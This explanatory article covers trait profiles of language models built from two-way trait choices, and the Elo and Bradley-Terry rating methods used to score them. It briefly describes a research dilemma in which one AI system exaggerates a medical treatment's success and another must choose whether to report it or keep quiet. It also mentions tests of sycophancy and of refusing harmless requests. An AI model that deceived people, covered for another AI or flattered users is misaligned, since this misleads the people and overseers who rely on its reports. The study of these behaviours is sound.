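# Ranking a language model's character traits from two-way choices with Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

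## How two-way trait choices become a character profile

A character profile of a language model is a list of traits, each with a number. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A trait is a manner the model can adopt on request, described in one word such as "methodical", "gentle" or "sarcastic". To build a profile, a researcher offers the model two traits at a time and records which one its reply shows, repeating this thousands of times with different pairs. A statistical procedure then uses these results to calculate each trait's number.

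Developers deliberately shape their assistants' manner in a stage called character training, and users notice the results. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, people complained of a colder and more mechanical personality. A character profile can express such impressions in numbers.

### One trial

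The design comes from Open Character Training, a project that Sharan Maiya and colleagues published in November 2025. In *Opening the black box of character training*, co-author Lambert (2025) compares the test to a tournament in which the chosen trait wins its match.

A trial begins with a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Under these instructions, the model must choose one of two traits, listed as choice 1 and choice 2, and answer in that manner for the whole conversation. It does not need to state or justify its choice. The model then receives a real user message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and writes a reply.

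Suppose the two traits are "methodical" and "playful", and the user wants to get red wine out of a carpet. Numbered steps with a reason for each would look methodical, and a mock-heroic account of fighting the stain would look playful. A second language model, the judge, reads the reply and decides which of the two traits it shows. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model with open weights, as the judge. Each trial produces one comparison, which records a winning trait and a losing trait. Draws aren't allowed, and a narrow preference is recorded the same way as an overwhelming one.

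The model never states which trait it chose, so the data contain only the judge's verdict. If a model chose "playful" but then wrote a dry list, its choice would be recorded as "methodical". This is partly intentional, because a choice counts only if it shows in the reply. It also means that the judge's errors are recorded as the model's preferences.

Besides the traits and the user's message, one phrase in the prompt varies. It tells the model to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the one that "feels most like you", or one "randomly". Maiya and colleagues varied the wording to check whether the changes they saw after character training held up under all three versions. The random version also works as a control. If a model really picked at random and acted on its pick, and the judge read every reply correctly, each trait would win about half its comparisons. Any clear ranking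 under this wording therefore reflects a lean the model wasn't asked to express. One possible lean is position bias, a tendency to choose the option listed first, or second, regardless of the trait.

The project used 144 traits and collected 25,000 responses. Some traits are near-synonyms ("systematic", "methodical", "structured") and some are opposites ("verbose" and "concise", "formal" and "casual"). A few, such as "organic" or "universal", are hard to picture as ways of answering an everyday question. Maiya and colleagues offered the list as a broad sample of interaction styles and did not claim it was complete.

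Krishna and colleagues reused the list and, with small changes, the method to test nine models from different developers, with 10,256 trials for each. In the resulting profiles, "structured" ranked first for six models and no lower than ninth for the other three. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom fifteen for all nine. The models differed most in the middle of the rankings, among traits such as "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful".

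### Why choices and not a questionnaire

Many researchers study a model's character by asking it about itself, usually with questionnaires from human psychology such as the Big Five inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. This takes less work than inferring traits from two-way choices, but Maiya and colleagues avoided it because of evidence that a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behavior. They cited two papers. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, 2024) examines whether such scales measure the personality that designers give a chatbot, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed numbers.

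Han and colleagues gave twelve models questionnaires, then tasks adapted from psychology experiments on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on humans predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models' tendency to defer to a user's opinion hardly changed.

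That last result raises a problem for the trait test, which also relies on an instruction in the prompt. If such instructions barely change a model's behavior, the judge may often be seeing the model's usual style, and "methodical" wins because the model is methodical regardless of the instruction. The problem is probably smaller here, because writing style is easier to change on request than sycophancy under pressure. Still, a comparison can reflect the model's habits as well as its choice, and we can't distinguish the two from the recorded results.

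In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether human questionnaires contain the wrong questions for models by writing 300 new items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' replies was only 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

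*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a 2026 ICML paper, partly defends self-reports. Broad personality traits predict specific acts weakly in humans too, so a weak link between a model's self-reported traits and its behaviour is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems. A fairer test would ask about the intention to do one particular thing, in a matching context. This objection applies more strongly to the Big Five studies than to Contreras, whose items described particular behaviours, although they asked about general tendencies and not about the conversation at hand.

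In the same study by Contreras, people and judge models agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the judges' verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. A judge choosing between "verbose" and "concise", which are both on the list of 144 traits, may therefore be measuring little more than length. Moving from self-reports to judged replies replaces one source of error with another, and only a check against human readers can show how large the new error is.

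### Forerunners and relatives

The idea of rating a model's preferences from its choices is slightly older than the trait test. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Maiya co-wrote, introduced LitmusValues, a procedure that ranks sixteen values such as privacy, truthfulness and care. The tested model faces dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been exaggerating the success of a medical treatment, and must either report this or keep quiet for the sake of patients who depend on the research. Another language model labels each action beforehand with the values that support it. When the tested model picks an action, the values behind that action win against the values behind the other. Chiu and colleagues computed a rating for each value from 3,000 dilemmas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reuses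 the dilemmas and scores the choices in the same way.

Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly, in 1,200 questions, which of two values mattered more to them. The models' stated rankings did not match the rankings from their choices. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy was fourteenth in both models' stated rankings and first in their rankings from choices. The rankings from choices were also more consistent, clearly for Claude but only slightly for GPT-4o. This comparison of consistency is loose, though, because it compares agreement across five wordings of a question with agreement across five subject areas.

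It is debatable how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When only the direct questions offered these options, and the analysis dropped the neutral answers, stated and chosen rankings matched much more closely; for one large Llama model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered them too, many models chose a neutral option so often that hardly any ranking was left, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The trait test also forces a choice, so a model with no preference between "tactical" and "strategic" must still produce a reply that the judge will assign to one of them.

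LitmusValues gives the model dilemmas that never name the values involved, and one action can represent several values, so a single choice may produce several wins. The trait test puts two trait words in the prompt, and exactly one of them wins. Having a single winner makes the trait data simpler to analyse, but showing the words makes it easier for a model to respond to the words themselves, for instance by avoiding "foolish" because it sounds bad.

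Both procedures rate things within one model, whereas most published ratings in this field compare models with each other. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has several models respond to the same situations and then judge one another's responses against a written standard, such as a set of principles about kindness. The judges don't know which model wrote each response, and the method gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. With that standard, the result is a ranking of the models by kindness.

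A profile ranks traits within one model, whereas EigenBench compares models with each other. If "gentle" has a higher rating in one model than in another, the first model favoured "gentle" more strongly over the rest of the list. A person who read the two models' replies side by side might still find the second one gentler.

### From choices to ratings

With 144 traits there are 10,296 possible pairs. Even 25,000 comparisons average fewer than three per pair, and with 10,256 comparisons on randomly drawn pairs, more than a third of the pairs would never come up. A table of win rates for every pair would be mostly noise and gaps. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings instead assume that each trait has a single strength that applies in all its comparisons, so they estimate 144 strengths rather than 10,296 win rates.

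The number that expresses this strength is the rating. It is defined by what it predicts: the gap between two ratings gives the probability that the model chooses one trait over the other. For traits i and j with ratings Ri and Rj,

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

The profile is the full list of these ratings for one model. Two methods use this curve to compute the ratings. Elo updating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, adjusts the two traits' ratings after each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, fits one strength per trait to all comparisons at once.

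The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The odds equal 10^(gap/400), so every 400-point increase in the gap multiplies the odds by ten.

| Gap in ratings | Odds | Higher-rated trait wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Rating gaps add up, so the method can estimate results for pairs that were never compared. If "methodical" is 100 points above "gentle", and "gentle" is 100 points above "playful", then "methodical" is 200 points above "playful" and should win 76% of the time. Statisticians usually work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of winning. One unit of log-odds corresponds to about 174 rating points.

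Only the differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 500 to every rating in a profile changes no prediction. Whoever computes the ratings must therefore choose an average by convention. Krishna and colleagues treat 1000 as neutral, and Chang and colleagues build their scale around 1500. ValueArena, the public leaderboard for EigenBench, shifts each set of results so that three reference models average 1500. Readers need to know the average to interpret a rating such as 1100. For example, Krishna and colleagues report that a group of creative traits averaged 757 in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A trait with that rating would win about one in five comparisons against a neutral trait at 1000.

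Both methods rank the traits in a single order, which assumes that the model's choices are transitive, meaning that if it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it also usually chooses A over C. A cycle is a set of three or more traits that breaks this rule, as when the model usually chooses "methodical" over "playful", "playful" over "gentle", and "gentle" over "methodical". No three ratings can reproduce this cycle, because the differences between them, taken in order around the cycle, would all have to be positive and yet add up to zero. Both methods still rate all three traits, and readers can't tell from the finished list that the choices formed a cycle.

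## Computing ratings one choice at a time with Elo updates

Elo updating starts every trait at the same rating, usually 1000 or 1500, and goes through the comparisons one by one, changing only the ratings of the two traits involved. For each of the two, the new rating R′ is

R′ = R + K(S − E)

R is the trait's rating before the comparison, and S is 1 if the trait wins and 0 if it loses. E, the expected score, is the trait's probability of winning, calculated by applying the rating curve to both traits' current ratings. S − E is positive after a win and negative after a loss, and it is farther from zero when the result was less likely. K, the K-factor, is a constant that converts this difference into rating points.

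Suppose K is 32. A trait that wins against an equally rated one gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. A trait that is 400 points ahead has an expected score of 0.91, so it gains only 3 points for a win but drops 29 for a loss. The other trait's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average of all the ratings stays at the starting value.

### A rule made for chess players

Chess players improve and decline, so a chess federation wants ratings that follow changes in their strength. Elo's rule tracks these changes by letting each new result reduce the influence of older ones, and it needs very little arithmetic. In chess, K is usually 32 for novices, whose ratings need to move quickly, and 16 for experienced players (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Elo Uncovered*).

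A language model doesn't change during the test unless someone retrains it, so its 25,000 trials could run in any order, or all at once, and should produce the same ratings. Elo updates nevertheless give different ratings when the trials are processed in a different order.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose "methodical" and "playful" both start at 1000, with K = 32, and each wins one of two comparisons between them. If "methodical" wins first, it rises to 1016 and "playful" falls to 984. "Playful" then has an expected score of 0.454, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.454) = 17.5 points when it wins the second comparison. It ends at about 1001.5 and "methodical" at about 998.5. If "playful" wins first, the final ratings are swapped. In both cases the later winner leads by about three points, although one win each gives no reason to rank either trait higher.

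Longer streaks distort the ratings more. If "methodical" wins ten times in a row and "playful" then wins ten, "playful" finishes about 130 points ahead. That gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 68%, even though each trait won half of the twenty comparisons. Random orders rarely contain such streaks, but a script could create them, for instance by running all the coding questions before all the personal ones.

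### Noise that more data does not remove

Even when the choices are processed in random order, the final ratings depend on which results came last. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives formulas for the size of this effect and for how quickly the influence of old results fades. Both formulas follow from a short calculation.

Take a trait that is evenly matched with its opponents. Each result moves its rating by about K/2 points, up or down, so each comparison adds K²/4 to the variance, the average squared distance from the correct rating. Errors also tend to correct themselves. A trait whose rating is too high has an expected score that is too high, so it gains less from wins and drops more after losses. Near an even match, one extra rating point raises the expected score by 1/(4s), where s is about 174, the number of rating points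 in one unit of log-odds. On average, then, each comparison removes a fraction K/(4s) of the error and about twice that fraction of the variance. The variance stops changing when the additions and removals are equal:

variance × K/(2s) = K²/4, so variance = sK/2 ≈ 87K

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the formula, so the ratings would fluctuate just as much after another hundred thousand trials.

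The fraction K/(4s) also determines how fast old results fade. At K = 32, each later comparison of a trait removes 4.6% of an earlier result's remaining effect. The time constant is 4s/K, or about 22 comparisons, after which about 37% of the effect is left. With 25,000 comparisons and 144 traits, each trait is in about 347 comparisons, and the last 22 carry 63% of the weight in its final rating. That rating is roughly as precise as one computed from 43 equally weighted comparisons, so most of the data is wasted.

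Szczecinski checked the noise formula by simulating 30 players with random pairings 200 times. When K averaged 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave 1,762. At K = 60, the figures were 5,220 and 5,807, so the formula is somewhat too low for large K. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the ratings eventually keep fluctuating in a stable pattern. They fluctuate around values that are usually slightly off the true strengths, and this error shrinks as K gets smaller.

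This noise can be mistaken for real preferences. If a model had no preferences, all 144 traits should be rated 1000, but a single pass at K = 32 would typically put the highest near 1140 and the lowest near 860. A gap that large predicts that the higher trait wins 83% of the time. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to call one rating higher than another only if the gap exceeds √(sK), which is 75 points at K = 32, and even that gap gives only 84% confidence. If 144 traits are spread evenly over 1,000 points, neighbours are seven points apart, which is too close to rank by this rule.

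### The price of a small K

A smaller K makes the ratings less noisy but slower to move from their starting value. The last two columns of the table below give the share of a trait's initial distance from its correct rating that remains, on average, after 142 and 347 comparisons. These are the average numbers of comparisons per trait in the studies by Krishna and colleagues and by Maiya and colleagues.

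| K | Eventual noise (standard deviation) | Time constant | Distance left after 142 | Distance left after 347 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points | 695 comparisons | 81% | 61% |
| 4 | 19 points | 174 comparisons | 44% | 14% |
| 16 | 37 points | 43 comparisons | 4% | under 1% |
| 32 | 53 points | 22 comparisons | under 1% | under 1% |

At K = 4, a trait that should be rated 1200 would on average have reached only about 1110 after 142 comparisons. A profile computed this way can have the traits in roughly the right order but still understate every gap between them. These figures are for evenly matched traits. For a trait that wins 91% of its comparisons, the noise is the same but the time constant is three times as long, so ratings for the strongest and weakest preferences lag the most. Slow convergence also occurs in football. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national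 teams and found that most teams' ratings had not yet converged.

### Averaging over many orders

The order of the comparisons carries no information, so a researcher can shuffle them, recompute the ratings from the start, and average the results over many shuffles. Boubdir and colleagues tested this in 2023. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, A and B, with a fixed probability that A would win. They then reshuffled the results up to 10,000 times, resetting both models' ratings to 1400 each time.

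When A's probability of winning was 60% or more, a single order gave stable ratings. Close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single order could leave the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. The average ratings stabilized at about 100 orders, so Boubdir and colleagues recommend using at least that many. Human judgments of real models gave similar results. Ratings were stable for a pair whose wins split 64 to 36. For a pair that split 51 to 49, they were volatile in a single order but stable over 100 orders with a fairly small K.

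Boubdir and colleagues also recommend a smaller K for closely matched models and a larger one where the differences are clear. But one of their simulations shows that a small K can produce the wrong ranking even for a close match. In it, A beat B with a probability of 75%, and B beat C with a probability of 51%. Averaged over 100 shuffled orders of the comparisons, K = 16 correctly put B ahead of C, by 1341 to 1333, but K = 1 put C ahead, by 1361 to 1343. Boubdir and colleagues attribute this to the slow updates. The simulation's design supports that explanation, because C took part in fewer comparisons than B, so its rating had moved less far from the starting value of 1400. Averaging couldn't correct this, because both models started at 1400 in every shuffle.

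The number of orders needed depends on K. In a trait study with 347 comparisons per trait and K = 32, the noise due to order alone is about 50 points with one order, 16 with ten, 5 with a hundred and less than 1 with 4,000. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks language models by the humour they write, averages ten orders at K = 32 as a check on its main method. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, averages 4,000 at the same K. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, uses K = 4 for stability and combines shuffling with 1,000 rounds of resampling.

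Shuffling the comparisons adds no data, so the standard errors of ratings averaged over shuffles measure only the effect of order. In the simulations by Boubdir and colleagues, these errors were about 3 points at K = 16, and more shuffles would have made them smaller still. Measuring the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons requires a different kind of standard error.

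### Replacing the updates with one fit

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem because it uses all the comparisons at once. The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, whatever their order. Elo updating approximates this in small steps. According to the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, each update moves the two ratings to make the latest result more probable. With a fixed K, the steps never get smaller, so the ratings keep fluctuating around the best values.

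One way to make the ratings settle is to reduce K gradually during the run. Another is to discard the early part of the run and average each trait's rating over the rest. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that such averages approach the true strengths. Both methods require choosing settings that a single fit doesn't need.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, argue that shuffling is a practical fix that doesn't remove the cause of the instability. Using 4,321 human votes on 20 chatbots, they found that Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 shuffles predicted votes almost as well as a single fit, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 and 0.1234. The two rankings differed mainly among three closely matched models. Switching to a single fit therefore adds little accuracy for someone who already averages over many orders, but it gives the same answer every time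 and has no K, starting value or number of shuffles to choose. Elo updating's one advantage is that it can add a new result without recalculating everything. That's useful for a chess federation, but a trait study has all its comparisons before anyone computes a rating, so a single fit is the better default.

### What the trait studies report

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, report calculating "Elo scores" from their 25,000 judgments. Krishna and colleagues refer to a "zero-sum ELO system". Neither paper's description of its method gives a K-factor, explains how the order of comparisons was handled, or makes clear whether the ratings came from sequential updates at all. The most common rating in the profiles that Maiya and colleagues measured before character training was about 1000, which is possible with or without sequential updates. Both teams published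 their code, so anyone who wants to reproduce a profile will have to look for these settings there.

The missing details matter less for Krishna and colleagues' average of 757 for creative traits in GPT-5.1, because it covers 17 traits and even the noise of a single pass at K = 32 would largely cancel out. The position of a single trait in the middle of the ranking is much less certain, because many traits there have similar ratings and an error of 50 points could move it past many of them.

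Studies use the name "Elo" both for sequential updates and for a single fit to all the comparisons. The "Elo" character ratings in ValueArena (2026) come from a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, converted to the Elo scale. Liu and colleagues likewise call the output of their single fit an ELO score. If a paper reports a K-factor, it used sequential updates, and the number of shuffles is worth checking. If it mentions maximum likelihood or logistic regression, it fitted all the comparisons together, so their order didn't affect the ratings.

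## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the choices at once

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two traits' strengths predicts how often each one wins. If p is the probability that a language model chooses trait i over trait j, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_i − s_j

The left side is the log-odds of choosing i, and s_i and s_j are the two strengths. This is the rating curve in different units, and multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, converts it to Elo points. The usual convention is to make the strengths average zero, then add 1000 to every rating.

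Rating gaps add, so odds multiply. If trait A is preferred to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that A is preferred to C by 6 to 1. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show that this rule is enough to derive the model, and they collect about two dozen other ways to arrive at it. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the model for chess in the late 1920s.

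### Finding the strengths

Any set of strengths implies a probability for every recorded result. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole record. It's easier to work with its logarithm:

ln L = Σ w_ij × ln p_ij

Here w_ij is the number of times trait i beat trait j, p_ij is the predicted probability that i beats j, and the sum covers every ordered pair of traits. The best-fitting strengths maximize ln L. If a finite maximum exists, there is only one, so the starting point of the search doesn't matter.

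Raising one trait's strength slightly changes ln L at a rate equal to the trait's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum this rate is zero for every trait, which gives the condition

wins of trait i = Σ n_ij × p_ij

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum covers all the other traits. In words, every trait's fitted wins equal its observed wins. Where Elo updating corrects for the difference S − E after each comparison, the single fit requires these differences to add up to zero over the whole record.

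No formula gives the strengths directly, but a short calculation, repeated a few times, finds them. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, works with π_i = e^(s_i), which is the odds that trait i wins against an average trait. The steps are:

1. Set every π to 1.
2. For the first trait, add up w_ij × π_j/(π_i + π_j) over all its opponents j. Divide the total by the sum of w_ji/(π_i + π_j) over the same opponents. The result is the trait's new π.
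3. Do the same for each of the other traits in turn, always using the newest values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.
5. Take the natural logarithm of each π, subtract the average of these logarithms, multiply by 173.7 and add 1000.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares each pair of three traits 20 times. "Methodical" beats "gentle" 14 to 6, "gentle" beats "playful" 14 to 6, and "methodical" beats "playful" 17 to 3. The totals are 31 wins for "methodical", 20 for "gentle" and 9 for "playful".

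In the first pass, every π is 1, so each fraction π_j/(π_i + π_j) is one half. For "methodical", the top of the division is 14/2 + 17/2 = 15.5 and the bottom is 6/2 + 3/2 = 4.5, so its new π is 3.44. The calculation for "gentle" already uses this value and gives 1.89. "Playful" then comes out at 0.72. Converted to ratings, the first three passes look like this:

| | Methodical | Gentle | Playful |
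|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After pass 1 | 1125 | 1021 | 854 |
| After pass 2 | 1152 | 997 | 850 |
| After pass 3 | 1149 | 1000 | 851 |

Further passes change nothing at this precision. The final ratings make the 60 results about 6,000 times as probable as three equal ratings would. They also come close to the observed count for every pair:

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
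|---|---|---|
| Methodical over gentle | 14 of 20 | 14.05 |
| Gentle over playful | 14 of 20 | 14.05 |
| Methodical over playful | 17 of 20 | 16.95 |

The predicted wins for "methodical" add up to 31, as the condition requires. But the condition applies only to the totals, so predictions for individual pairs can differ from the actual results. Suppose "methodical" had beaten "gentle" 20 to 0, "gentle" had beaten "playful" 20 to 0, and "methodical" had beaten "playful" by only 11 to 9. The totals would still be 31, 20 and 9, so the ratings would still be 1149, 1000 and 851. The model would then predict 17 wins for "methodical" over "playful", instead of the actual 11.

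In any Bradley-Terry fit, once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the ratings depend only on each trait's total wins. Different results between pairs can therefore give the same ratings, so anyone judging a profile also needs the predicted and observed win counts for each pair. With 144 traits and two or three comparisons per pair, the counts for single pairs are too noisy, but counts for groups of similar traits can be used instead.

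### Speed and software

Zermelo's iteration reaches the same answer more slowly. In Newman's tests on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method needed an average of 1,270 passes and the faster one needed 12. The gain was smaller on a real data set closer in size to a trait study (76,632 votes on 67 political figures), where the average fell from 54 to 8. At this scale either method finishes quickly on an ordinary computer.

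Using the newest values matters because Newman's faster iteration may never converge if it updates all the traits simultaneously, as Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. This can happen with only two traits. If "methodical" beats "gentle" 14 to 6, the correct ratio of their π values is 14/6, or 2.33. Starting from a ratio of 1, simultaneous updates alternate between 5.44 and 1 forever, while updating one trait at a time gives 2.33 at the first step.

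Most researchers won't need to write the iteration themselves, because a Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The data table has one row per comparison and one column per trait. Each row has 1 in the column of the trait listed first, −1 in the column of the trait listed second, and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the first trait won. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind a public leaderboard of language models, fits the same model in a few lines of Python and reports an uncertainty interval for each rating.

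### When no finite fit exists

Some records have no best-fitting strengths. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which player A wins all five games against player B. The win probability that best fits this record is 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap between the players' strengths. But five games are hardly enough to conclude that B will never win.

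The same thing happens when no trait in a group ever loses to a trait outside it. Raising the whole group's strengths always makes the record more probable, so the search never reaches a maximum. A finite fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the traits into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

In a trait study, the most likely cause of this problem is a single very unpopular trait, such as "foolish", that wins none of its comparisons. A trait that wins 1% of its comparisons in the long run has a 24% chance of winning none of 142, as in the study by Krishna and colleagues, and about a 3% chance of winning none of 347, as in the study by Maiya and colleagues. Software often gives no clear warning when this happens. It stops searching after a set number of steps and prints a large but finite rating that depends on when it stopped.

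Deleting the trait would remove the problem along with one of the clearest findings in the data. The usual remedy is regularization, which changes the fit so that extreme strengths carry a cost. In the most common form, called a ridge or L2 penalty, the fit maximizes

ln L − λ × Σ s_i²

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows without limit as a strength moves away from zero, so the fitted strengths are always finite.

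Adding fictitious comparisons has almost the same effect as a ridge penalty and is easier to picture. Glickman describes a "phantom player" with a fixed strength of zero, against which every trait has one win and one loss. A researcher can give these two results full weight or a fraction of it. For strengths near zero, they act much like a ridge penalty with λ equal to a quarter of that weight. Newman arrives at the full-weight version by assuming in advance that a trait's chance of beating an average trait is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

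Glickman also describes adding a small number of wins, δ, to both sides of every pair. This works for 30 baseball teams but is poorly suited to a trait study. With δ = 0.5, each of the 10,296 pairs gains one fictitious comparison, for a total slightly above the 10,256 real comparisons that Krishna and colleagues collected for each language model. The phantom player at full weight adds only 288 comparisons.

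### What regularization costs

Every form of regularization pulls ratings toward the average. In the worked example, adding a full-weight phantom player changes the ratings from 1149, 1000 and 851 to 1142, 1000 and 858. The pull weakens as the number of real comparisons grows, so it barely affects a typical trait with 142 comparisons.

For a trait that never wins, the penalty almost entirely determines the rating. Suppose "foolish" loses all 142 of its comparisons, against opponents rated 1000. Its rating is about 138 with the phantom player at full weight and about −261 at a tenth of that weight. The losses put "foolish" at the bottom but don't determine how far down. Large reported differences between language models in their lowest-rated traits may therefore reflect little more than the penalty.

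Glickman and the Stanford slides both recommend choosing the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the strengths on part of the comparisons, testing how well they predict the rest, and keeping the penalty that predicts best. Glickman also recommends looking at the whole curve of predictive performance against penalty size, because a flat curve means that many settings would do equally well. Reported values of λ are not always directly comparable, since Glickman multiplies λ by the sum of squared strengths and the Stanford slides multiply it by half that sum. Some software also applies a penalty by default. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the default penalty for logistic regression lowers the rating of "methodical" in the example from 1149 to 1135.

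A penalty can also make a fit look more informative than it is. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two questions and then answer the chosen one. They split 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and compared questions only within a group, but they fitted all 200 strengths together with a penalty of 0.1.

The fit could not determine the distance between any two groups without the penalty, which makes the strengths in each group average exactly zero, whether that group's questions are appealing or dull. A rating gap between questions from different groups is therefore not based on any comparisons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their averages by type of question are more reliable, because each group contains one question of every type. In a trait study with randomly drawn pairs, thousands of comparisons will connect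 all 144 traits, so this problem arises only if someone splits the list into separate batches. A few traits shared between batches would connect them.

### Adding a term for position

The fit can measure position bias if the data record which trait the prompt listed first. The equation gains one constant:

log-odds that the first-listed trait wins = α + s_first − s_second

A positive α means a bias toward the first option, and a negative α means a bias toward the second. In the logistic regression, α is the intercept.

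Wang and colleagues included this term, and many of their estimates of it were large. Besides the questions, they offered pairs of work tasks from different industries. On these, Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward the first option by 964 Elo points, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward the second by 639 points. Language models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction on the work tasks, compared with 417 for the others.

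A position bias measured in one test may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second option by 284 points on questions, but the first by 196 points on work tasks. The trait test differs from both because its options are single words in a system prompt, so α has to be estimated from the trait data.

Many researchers instead randomise the order, or show each pair in both orders and pool the results. On average, both methods stop position from favouring any particular trait, but position still shrinks the gaps between traits. Suppose "methodical" is 200 points stronger than "playful" and the language model favours the first option by 400 points. When the prompt lists "methodical" first, its advantage is 600 points and it wins 97% of the time. When the prompt lists it second, it is effectively 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. The average is 60%, from which a fit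 without α would estimate a gap of only 74 points.

This shrinkage matters most when comparing language models. If two models had identical preferences, the one with the stronger position bias would still appear to have a flatter profile. Position bias can also create cycles in the raw results. Including α adds only one parameter for the whole data set, so there is little reason to leave it out.

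Using a single α assumes that position has the same effect on every pair. If position matters more for traits that are hard to tell apart, such as "tactical" and "strategic", α is an average of different effects. It also can't separate the language model's position bias from the judge's if both see the traits in the same order. Randomizing the order separately for the judge and adding a second constant to the equation would separate the two biases.

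### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

Some trials in the trait test may not produce a winner because the language model refuses the user's request, its reply shows neither trait, or the judge's answer is unreadable. How researchers handle these trials can change the ratings more than any choice of fitting method.

Dropping failed trials is simplest. It does little harm if failures are rare and unrelated to the traits, as when a server times out. It's riskier when failures depend on the traits. For example, if a language model usually writes a neutral reply when the prompt offers "foolish" or "sarcastic", dropping the neutral replies leaves only the unusual trials in which it adopted one of the two.

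Another common solution is to count half a win for each side, as chess does with draws. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, do this with answers they can't parse. This keeps every trial, but it treats a formatting error as evidence that the two options are equally attractive.

Suppose that in 100 trials "methodical" wins 8, "playful" wins 2 and 90 have no winner. If the researcher drops the 90, "methodical" leads by 241 points. If the researcher instead counts each of the 90 as half a win for both traits, the lead is 21 points.

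Davidson's model, which the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, makes the tie a third possible result with its own probability:

P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

The tie parameter ν is larger when ties are more common. Two equally strong traits tie with probability ν/(ν + 2), and ties become rarer as the gap between the traits grows. In the example, Davidson's model reproduces all three counts with a gap of 241 points and ν = 22.5. The gap alone would suggest a strong preference for "methodical", so a reader also needs ν to see that the language model hardly ever showed that preference. With many traits, Davidson's gaps no longer equal the gaps fitted without ties, because frequent ties between two traits also count as evidence that they are close.

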